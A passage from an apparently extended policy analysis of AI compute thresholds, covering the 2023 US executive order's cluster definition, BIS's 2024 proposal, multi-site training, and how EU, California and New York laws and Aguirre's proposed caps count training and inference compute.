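No cable runs directly from A to C, but every link between them is faster than 100 Gbit/s, so A, B and C count as one set. D does not count because its only link is too slow. The test has to include indirect connections because no machine in a large cluster has its own cable to each of the thousands of others. Data passes through switches and other machines, so a rule that required direct cables would cover hardly any clusters.

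The same logic makes it harder to divide a cluster on paper. If the owner replaces the 50 Gbit/s cable with a faster one, D joins the set, along with everything that has a fast link to D. An owner who wants two separate clusters must therefore slow every link between them.

It is unclear whether the 100 Gbit/s limit applies to each cable or to all the cables between two machines combined. A link of exactly 100 Gbit/s, a standard speed for network equipment, is not "over" the limit. If an owner ran a thousand such cables between two halls, together they would carry 100,000 Gbit/s. A regulator could reasonably count them as one network that exceeds the limit, but the owner could argue that no single cable does.

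### How many H100s make 10^20 operations per second

The speed condition uses the cluster's theoretical maximum speed, which anyone can calculate by multiplying the number of chips by the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The owner can't lower this figure by running the chips inefficiently. But a chip has several maximum speeds, depending on how many bits it uses for each number.

At 16 bits, an H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second, so reaching the threshold takes 10^20 ÷ (9.895 × 10^14), or about 101,000 chips. At 8 bits, the chip is twice as fast, so half as many are enough. Nvidia also advertises a figure "with sparsity," which doubles the speed again by assuming that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero.

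| How one counts | Operations per second, one H100 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989.5 trillion | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | about 25,300 |

A cluster of 75,000 H100s would therefore be reportable if its speed were measured at 8 bits, but not at 16. The chip export rules avoid this problem by multiplying speed by bit length, but the order had no such correction. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favors the higher, 8-bit figure, though a company that trains only with 16-bit numbers could reply that its maximum "for training AI" is the lower one.

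Newer chips reach the threshold in a smaller building. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 2025 study by Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, puts a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at 3.6 × 10^17 8-bit operations per second. About 280 of these racks, or 20,000 chips, reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. They need roughly 55 megawatts, including cooling, based on the study's power figures.

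A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40% utilization, performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A developer with half as many chips needs 58 days and does not have to report its cluster, although the order's separate duty for models still applies if training uses more than 10^26 operations.

For foreign customers of American cloud companies, the size of a training run would not have triggered a report by itself. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs. Until the department set its own criteria, a run counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the conditions of place, network and speed. A foreign customer could therefore have trained a model well above 10^26 operations on the half-size cluster without the cloud company having to report it. The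 same was true of any other cluster outside the definition.

### Three arrangements that test the wording

If a company owns 120,000 H100s, their combined maximum at 16-bit precision is about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which is above the threshold. Half of them would fall below it, at about 6 × 10^19.

If the company puts 60,000 chips in each of two buildings on one campus and joins them with 400 Gbit/s links, whether it has to report them depends on what "datacenter" means. If it means a building, the chips don't meet the place condition, and neither half is large enough to report on its own. If it means a campus, all 120,000 chips count together. Industry usage is little help because companies use the word for both.

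If the two halves are in different states, the place condition excludes the pair on any ordinary reading, no matter how fast the fiber between them is. The company might also argue, though it would not need to, that a long-distance line isn't "data center networking."

The company could instead keep all the chips in one building and slow the links between the two halves to 100 Gbit/s. The machines would still be in a single data center, but under the network condition they would count as two sets, each below the threshold. The slower links would also slow training, by an amount that depends on how often the two halves need to exchange data.

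All three arrangements avoid the reporting requirement only if one counts operations at 16-bit precision. At 8 bits, 60,000 H100s exceed 10^20 operations per second, so the company would have two clusters to report wherever it put them. The order did not specify a precision, and that choice could matter more than the buildings or the network speed.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It would have covered machines "transitively connected" by data center networking faster than 300 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. BIS tripled the order's network figure and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data center, without giving a reason for either change.

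Removing the place condition broadens the definition so that it can cover machines in several buildings, but raising the network figure narrows it to exclude clusters whose links run at, say, 200 Gbit/s. Machines like the GB200 racks, which have 400 Gbit/s ports, would still have met the network condition.

| Arrangement | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Two buildings on one campus, 400 Gbit/s links | Unclear: "datacenter" could mean building or campus | Covered |
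| Two distant sites, fast fiber | Not covered: place | Covered if the fiber is "data center networking" |
| One building, halves joined at 100 Gbit/s | Not covered: network | Not covered: network |

The proposal's wording is inconsistent for distant sites. The text of the regulation uses "data center networking," while BIS's summary one page earlier has only "networking." A line between two data centers is certainly networking, but whether it is "data center networking" is debatable, and the two-site company would have had good reason to argue that it was not.

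BIS also settled part of the counting problem. It excluded sparsity, which removes the bottom row of the H100 table, and specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, as is usual in the industry. Otherwise, an owner could have counted it as one and claimed that the threshold was about 202,000 H100s at 16 bits. BIS still didn't choose between 16 and 8 bits, so the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold could differ by a factor of two.

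Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any large training run or new cluster they had planned for the next six months, and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all large, and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It had already sent a mandatory survey to model developers in January 2024. Companies would have reported their own figures, and Ansari points out that neither the order nor its European counterpart set up an independent way to check them.

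Business groups objected to the reporting requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, complained that owners couldn't tell what they had to do about clusters they had already reported and still ran, and asked that owners be allowed to confirm that nothing had changed. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) warned on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that compute thresholds could miss strong models and burden open-source projects.

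The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wanted BIS to go further. Its proposals, set out in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), included a registry of chips for tracking large concentrations of hardware. A registry would record chips and their owners, so officials could add up a company's holdings without first deciding where one cluster ends and another begins. They would still need other evidence to learn which chips were working together.

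President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Ansari instead names Executive Order 14179. The revocation ended the duty to report clusters and withdrew the instruction that BIS's proposal was meant to carry out, and no court or agency ever had to decide what "a single datacenter" meant.

### Training one model at several large sites

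The place condition matched how companies had usually trained large models, with closely connected chips in one data center. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI examined whether this was still technically necessary by planning a training run on 10 gigawatts of power, roughly the total for all Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2024. No single location in the United States could easily supply that much, so the plan spreads the chips over 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them in a ring with about 4,800 km of fiber.

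Each site holds a full copy of the model. The sites split a large batch of training data, and each calculates how its share would change the parameters. They then combine their results over the fiber, and every site makes the same update before starting the next batch. This method is called data parallelism. Sites may have to wait for one another, so the plan's feasibility depends on how long the exchange takes compared with the calculation.

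Epoch AI assumes a model of 72 trillion parameters and a run of about 100 days with 1.8 million updates. That leaves about 4.8 seconds for each update. The study allows the exchange to take 5% of this time, or about a quarter of a second. Two things use it up:

- Distance: a signal in fiber needs 5 microseconds per kilometer, so going around the ring takes 24 milliseconds.
- Volume: 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each come to about 1.15 million gigabits. At 6 million Gbit/s, sending them takes about 190 milliseconds.

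The total is just under 220 milliseconds, so even if the chips did nothing else during the exchange, the run would last only about five days longer. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, not counting the chips. The order would have treated the sites as 23 separate clusters, even though together they could perform up to about 2 × 10^22 operations per second, 200 times its threshold, and the links between them would be 60,000 times as fast as its network condition required.

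The study calculated this result but did not demonstrate it. The power plants in the study are unlikely to have that much capacity available for data centers in practice, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get enough power. Long links add points of failure, and building in many states means dealing with many permitting authorities. A future training method might also need more communication than the fiber could carry. However, Epoch AI modeled a kind of training that is harder to spread across sites than data generation or reinforcement learning.

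Developers have already trained models in more than one building. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI used several data centers for GPT-4.5 and Google did so for Gemini 1.5, although neither company has disclosed the distances. They also estimate, from the likely size of the run, that Gemini 2.5 took two to 20 groups of 8,960 Google chips, probably in two to four buildings. According to Epoch AI, those buildings were near each other. Twenty groups would have a combined maximum of about 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. If the chips were split evenly, no building would have reached 10^20, so the order would have covered the hardware only if "datacenter" meant the whole campus. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the two-building case can arise in practice.

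The evidence for training over long distances is thinner. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 km apart. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its new Atlanta data center to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job," and the company says it built so far apart because of land and power. But Microsoft is the seller, and its announcement names no model that it or a customer has trained across both sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the network lets the company assign different kinds of work to different sites. Two sites could therefore train one model together one month and run unrelated jobs the next,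 with no change to the cables.

Single sites are also still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Sites of this size would have been reportable under the order whether or not they were linked to others. Even the smallest of the 23 sites in the Epoch AI plan, with about 1,530 racks, has a maximum of 5.5 × 10^20. The place condition would therefore seldom have exempted the largest developers from reporting, but the government would have received a list of sites that didn't show which of them worked as one.

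The condition would have made a real difference for smaller sites. Ten sites of just under 55 megawatts each, filled with GB200 racks, would all be below 10^20 operations per second. With fast fiber between them, they could together perform about 2.6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 30% utilization. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that such a network would be hard to hide, because each site would still be conspicuous and laying the fiber would be a large construction project. That is a good answer to concealment but not to structuring, because none of the ten sites was a reportable cluster and their owner would have had no need to hide them.

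Ordinary internet connections are a much weaker substitute for dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as leading models.

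## Training-run thresholds in Europe, California and New York: what counts toward the total

The European Union, California and New York all apply their thresholds to training runs. Unlike the executive order's cluster definition, these thresholds don't depend on where the chips are, so a developer can't get below them by moving chips to another building. But it may be able to move work out of training and into an activity that the law doesn't count, such as having an older model write the training data.

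### Three laws and two numbers

The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers," the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Heavier duties begin above 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

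Most of the detailed counting rules are in the guidelines, not the Act. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Amendments that entered into force a week earlier did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

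California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Every developer of such a model must publish information about it and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

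New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and a revenue limit of $500 million. A model outside California's definition will therefore usually be outside New York's too.

### Which operations go into the total

Under the Act's preamble, the EU total, called cumulative training compute, includes pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training), synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to make the model more capable before its release. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. California's definition lists a few activities and has no general rule, so it omits several inputs.

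| Input | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | No, if only the lessons are used | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, but not training the reward model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes if the data is private, no if it is public | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | No | Not mentioned |
| Training models that are later merged | Yes | Unclear |
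| Compute spent by another company | Depends on how the developer uses the result | Probably counts toward the model but not the developer |

Under the EU guidelines, providers can leave out compute that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans," such as exploratory research or a failed experiment in generating data. The guidelines don't mention failed training runs, but the same reasoning should apply. If a company abandoned a run after 2 × 10^24 FLOP and started again from scratch with better settings, those operations wouldn't count, but they would if it continued from the partly trained model, because they helped produce the parameters it kept.

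This makes the total hard to check from outside. Cloud companies also bill for abandoned runs, so a regulator would need records from the developer to see which operations it had discarded.

Fine-tuning by the original developer counts in all three places. The European guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as work on the same model, both before and after release. A provider that releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then makes three updates of 10^24 FLOP each would cross the threshold with the third. This seems to go further than the preamble, which refers only to work before deployment, but the guidelines tell providers to monitor their total throughout the model's life.

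California's Senate Bill 53 closes a gap in the vetoed Senate Bill 1047. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the earlier bill would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the model it started from was already above 10^26 operations. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 and stayed outside the bill. Senate Bill 53 counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

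In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a second model (the reward model) often scores them, and the developer adjusts the first model to favor the better answers. Under the EU's general rule, the compute for both writing and adjusting should count, but the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the reward model. California counts reinforcement learning as a whole, which on a natural reading includes writing the answers. If the developer instead had a model write the same answers in advance and saved them as a dataset, it would be doubtful whether California's definition included the compute used to write them.

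Merging means combining the parameters of several trained models, for instance by averaging them. The guidelines add up the training compute of all the models combined, so merging three models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This prevents a developer from staying below the threshold by splitting one large run into three small ones and merging the results. The total also includes the compute used to train any existing model whose parameters are the starting point for a new one.

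The EU rule also avoids the executive order's ambiguity between 8-bit and 16-bit operations. It counts every operation equally, and training a given model takes about the same number of operations at either precision, with only the training time changing.

### When synthetic data decides the result

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Another model generated part of the training data, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

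- With the data counted: 8 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.
- Without it: 8 × 10^24, which is below.

In the EU, the answer depends on whether the data is public. If the company keeps it private, the compute used to generate it counts, including the compute used for samples the company threw away. In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. If our company had also kept only one sample in ten, and could leave out the rest, its data would add 3 × 10^23 and the total would be 8.3 × 10^24. The rule on discarded samples can therefore determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

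If the data is publicly accessible, the company can leave out all 3 × 10^24. The Commission's reason is that a developer that collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which parts a model wrote. But the exception doesn't specify who must have published the data or when, so a company could apparently bring its total down to 8 × 10^24 by publishing its own dataset. That would give competitors a dataset that was expensive to make, which is probably a stronger deterrent than anything in the guidelines.

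The 30% margin of error could also take this model below the threshold, since an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 would be within 30% of a true total of 1.1 × 10^25. But the provider would have to document how it arrived at its estimate, so it couldn't subtract 30% from a total it knew to be correct.

For California, the same example has to be ten times larger, with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of training and 3 × 10^25 of data generation. The combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold. But the state's definition lists the training run and later changes to the model, not the preparation of data, so probably only the 8 × 10^25 counts. The developer could argue that California's lawmakers did not mention synthetic data, although European lawmakers did so expressly.

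### When a small model learns from a large one

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher." Suppose the teacher is the model from the earlier example, which has 400 billion parameters and was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It generates 5 trillion tokens of text, and a student with 70 billion parameters trains on them.

Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the teacher uses 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training takes about six, so training the student uses 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

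| What one counts for the student | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Its own training | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Its own training and the teacher's writing | 6.1 × 10^24 |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 4.2 × 10^25 |

The EU uses the second row if the text is private and the first if it is public. The guidelines expressly exclude the teacher's training, even though the student might be much worse without it. The student is below 10^25 under the first two rows and would exceed it only under the third.

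The compute the teacher uses to generate text still limits this technique somewhat. Each private token adds about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP to the student's total, two-thirds of it from the teacher. The student would cross the EU threshold after about 8.2 trillion tokens. A developer that wanted to use more data would have to choose a smaller teacher or student, or publish the text.

The European position is less clear when a company distills its own model, as companies often do. The guidelines treat all later development of a model by its provider as part of the same model, and mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the student is legally a later version of the teacher, the teacher's duties apply to it whatever its own total. If it is a new model with its own training run, the exclusion applies and its total is 6.1 × 10^24.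 The exclusion would have little purpose if every student were the same model as its teacher, so treating the student as a new model seems the better reading.

Pistillo and Villalobos discuss a developer that secretly trains a large teacher model, uses it to produce a student below the threshold, and sells only the student. The EU guidelines partly address this by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service it provides to others. A teacher used only to produce a commercial model arguably meets that description. In California, a company's status as a frontier developer depends on whether it trains a model above 10^26 operations, even if it never releases that model, so keeping the teacher private would not exempt the company from the law.

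Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, or making the threshold ten times lower for any distilled model. Either change would cover the student in the example, but could also cover developers with few resources. A team of six built Orca, a model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The first version of New York's act addressed this by covering a model distilled from a frontier model only if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments then rewrote the definitions largely to match California's, which have no clause about distillation.

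### When another company continues the training

A company can also continue training a model that someone else trained. If every such change made the company a provider, the EU would have to regulate a huge number of small projects. At the end of 2024, the online model library Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone.

The EU guidelines therefore make a modifier the provider of the changed model only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the change must have used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission concedes that few modifications reach this level today, and its *General FAQ* says that most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

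A modifier often doesn't know the original model's training total because the first company kept it secret. If the modifier can't estimate it either, and the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In our example, this limit is less than a third of the one that would apply if the modifier knew the total, so the rule is stricter.

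The one-third rule also leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.15 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. The second company does not become a provider because it added only 28% of the original compute, and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. On a plain reading of the guidelines, nobody has to notify the Commission of the combined model.

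If the first company had done the extra training itself, or paid the second to do it, all the training would count toward one total, because the guidelines include work "on behalf of the provider." This is close to a test of common control, meaning whether one company directs all the work. Two independent companies can therefore use a total of up to about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP before the second becomes a provider. That is a fairly small allowance, and the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

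California's law applies its threshold to models and developers separately. If a company fine-tunes someone else's model, the model's total appears to include both the original training and the fine-tuning. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model another firm trained with 9 × 10^25 would therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. The law places its duties on developers, so the company that did the fine-tuning would probably have none.

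### How much compute the substitutes save

Even a complete count of training compute would miss some substitutes, because they produce a better model from the same compute. A developer that combines two smaller runs may produce a capable model whose total compute is still below the threshold, even when all of it is counted. The more compute these substitutes save, the more serious the problem is.

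The tenfold saving that Pistillo and Villalobos use for distillation is a rough summary of very different results. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less training compute, a 2.5-fold saving. TinyBERT, a small language model from 2019, was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. In a related technique, where an existing system demonstrates a task to a new one, the new system needed 9.6 times fewer training steps. Compute, model size and training steps are different measures, and a model ten times smaller than its teacher isn't necessarily as capable. The saving can be large, but these results don't justify applying a factor of ten to every distilled model.

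Expanding a small trained model into a larger one saves less compute. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, training the small model took 1% of the total compute, and the expanded models then matched ordinary ones with about half the compute. A developer could keep both the initial training and the expansion below the threshold even though their sum exceeds it, but the EU rule counts the compute behind any reused parameters. The developer could also match the capability of a 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP model using only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The rule wouldn't cover that model, because even a complete count is below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or even to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest saving.

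Their proposal to count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute comes from a formula for how models improve with scale. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and in the data they use, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. To lower the loss by 2%, a developer has to multiply compute by:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%. Pistillo and Villalobos chose 2% because random variation in the loss is about 1%, so a smaller improvement might be chance. By the same formula, the EU's limit of one-third for modifiers corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4%. But their threshold is for deciding when fine-tuning should count toward the total, while the Commission's is for deciding when a second company should become responsible.

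A formula based on average loss can miss a large improvement in one skill. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1–1% of the original training compute. A developer using it would be far below both percentages. Pistillo and Villalobos also propose adding some of the compute used to run a model, which none of the three laws counts.

Better algorithms are the hardest substitute for compute to write into a definition, because developers benefit from them without doing anything unusual. At the rates of progress Barnett cites, a capability that takes just over 10^26 FLOP today would take just under 10^25 in seven to 25 months. By then, a new model as capable as one California would regulate today could fall outside even the EU presumption.

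Whether lawmakers should lower the thresholds depends on what the thresholds are for. If the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, the number has to fall as algorithms improve. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, has this aim. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day probably has to rise, because leading developers keep using more compute. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models," and the Commission says that this is not a fixed level. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fit that definition less well every year, as a growing number of ordinary models crossed it.

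### A first filter and the tests behind it

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that they select models for a closer look, not that they measure danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, recommends using them to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Heim and Koessler (2024), calls them an "initial filter." A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, whereas capability tests need a model to test. Very few small companies can afford enough compute to reach the thresholds.

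At the end of 2024, the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about right for selecting the top 20 models. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, around 20 known models had passed it and none had passed 10^26. But a fixed threshold can't keep matching that group. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, because developers now improve models through synthetic data and longer reasoning. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, and that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees.

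Calling the threshold a filter does not fully answer the critics' objection, because a filter can miss dangerous models. Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, argues that the EU threshold encourages providers to design models that fall below it without making them less dangerous. Ansari cites Sara Hooker's stronger claim that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not consistently mean more risk. If Hooker is right, testing the capabilities of only those models above the threshold would mean testing the wrong ones.

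The EU Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The student at 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the model that two companies trained to 1.15 × 10^25 could both come under the heavier duties. Designation depends on the model's capabilities or impact, so it doesn't matter which substitute the developer used. But someone has to notice the model first, and the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision, whereas a provider above the threshold has them automatically.

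A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can also argue that the model shouldn't be classified as posing systemic risk. It has to show, with evidence such as actual or predicted test results, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. It can't rely on added safety measures, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. This option protects a company that used a lot of compute but got a mediocre model. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, so a provider can't escape them merely by objecting.

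Both procedures need a way to compare capabilities. A study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, reduces the scores to a few measures that account for most of the differences between models, so officials can see which models are near the top. This would catch a distilled model that performed like its teacher on the chosen tests. It would be less reliable if the tests didn't measure a dangerous skill, or if a developer deliberately kept its model's scores low.

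California and New York give regulators no comparable power to designate a model below 10^26. Their second test is revenue, which mainly serves to protect small developers from rules that are too demanding. Revenue is harder to reduce through better engineering than training cost, which California's vetoed bill used with a threshold of $100 million. Counting affiliates' revenue also stops a large group from avoiding the test by placing its model in a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A new company with billions from investors and few customers could train a model well above 10^26 operations and still avoid the heavier duties.

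When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the earlier bill in 2024, he questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation instead of a system's actual risks. A year later he signed a law that kept the same number of operations. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The European Commission can change its threshold, or add benchmarks, without a new act of Parliament. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) described an internal note that put a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities. The note listed the criteria for systemic risk, which might have made the threshold matter less, among the items to set aside.

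## Aguirre's proposed cap on training and on running speed

The European, Californian and New York laws count the computing power that goes into making and updating a model. How much a company uses to run the finished model is up to the company. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes to limit both. Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, argues in this essay that governments should stop companies from building AI that surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. He wants two worldwide limits on computing power as a backstop:

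- Training: 10^27 FLOP in total, ten times the threshold in California and New York.
- Running speed: 10^20 FLOP/s for a system in operation.

Exceeding either limit would make a system illegal, so a company couldn't escape the ban by staying under just one of them, as it could with the 2022 chip rule. *How to not build AGI*, the chapter with Aguirre's detailed proposals, sets much lower thresholds for reporting. Companies would report every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first through quarterly estimates and eventually through a cryptographic record attached to each output.

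The speed limit matches the 2023 executive order's threshold for clusters, which is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. But the order covered hardware that could reach this speed, whereas Aguirre's limit covers systems that actually run at it. A company could own 200,000 H100s as long as no single system used more than about half of them.

Aguirre counts in 16-bit operations, which settles a question the order left open, though he adds that other number lengths still need conversion factors. Number lengths are easy to mix up. His own notes correctly equate 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, but they also equate it with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. By Epoch AI's figures for that generation of chips, the number is about 400 at 16 bits, so he seems to have used the B200's speed for shorter numbers.

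### What goes into the totals

The counting method in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* starts with what Aguirre calls a compute causal graph. For any output of an AI model, this graph contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. If another model wrote some of the training data, the graph includes that model's computations too, and so on back to the point where a person made "a significant change to the input." Aguirre counts a computation when it is unclear whether it belongs in the graph.

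The appendix derives three quantities from the graph:

- Training Compute: everything behind a trained model, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- Output Compute: everything behind one particular output, including the training of each model that contributed to it.
- Inference Compute Rate: the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

This count is much broader than the European one. It includes the training of a teacher model, so the 70-billion-parameter student from the earlier example would total 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.1 × 10^24. The count excludes trial models that the developer discards "on the basis of human judgment." If a program picked the best of ten trial models, all ten would presumably count, but if an employee picked the same one, the other nine would not.

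The essay is inconsistent about what the first limit covers. The appendices apply 10^27 FLOP to training, but the main chapter applies it to the total compute behind any output, which includes running the model. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the appendices' version, the model can work on a task indefinitely. Under the chapter's version, it has 10^26 operations left unless a person makes a significant change, and at the maximum speed those last about 12 days. The chapter's version is stricter and seems closer to the purpose, because it prevents a system from making up for the speed limit by working for months.

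### How much running can replace training

A cap on training does not stop a trained model from gaining ability by reasoning for longer, sampling many answers or running as several copies that divide the work. In Aguirre's example of dividing the work, one copy proposes several solutions to a mathematical problem, a second checks them and a third combines the results.

He also objects to speed in itself. He writes that a chief executive can supervise a large company but probably couldn't if everyone else in it worked a hundred times as fast.

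The philosopher Toby Ord also warned, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), that growth in inference could derail governance based on training compute thresholds. A later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), says more cautiously that this growth could "potentially undermine" such measures. It also distinguishes inference for customers from inference that a developer uses to train the next model. Under Aguirre's causal graph, inference used to train the next model would count as training, leaving the speed limit to cover inference for customers.

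The seriousness of the problem depends on how much inference it takes to replace a given amount of training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a 2023 rule of thumb that a developer can cut either one about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simpler version, in which doubling training and halving inference leaves performance unchanged.

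*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how much extra inference makes up for less training on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens of inference to match a 10^25 FLOP model that used 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, but each one takes less compute because the model is smaller. If both developers divided their compute between model size and data in the usual proportions, the smaller model has about a third of the parameters, so it needs only about 4.5 times as many operations. The paper also reports that training a model to reason before it answers was worth as much as ten times more training compute on three science and mathematics tests.

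Other results differ widely, partly because they measure different kinds of training:

- Reinforcement learning. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord compared two charts for OpenAI's o1 model on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%, so he estimated that matching the first gain would take 10,000 times more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) doubts that one can conclude much from this, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis.
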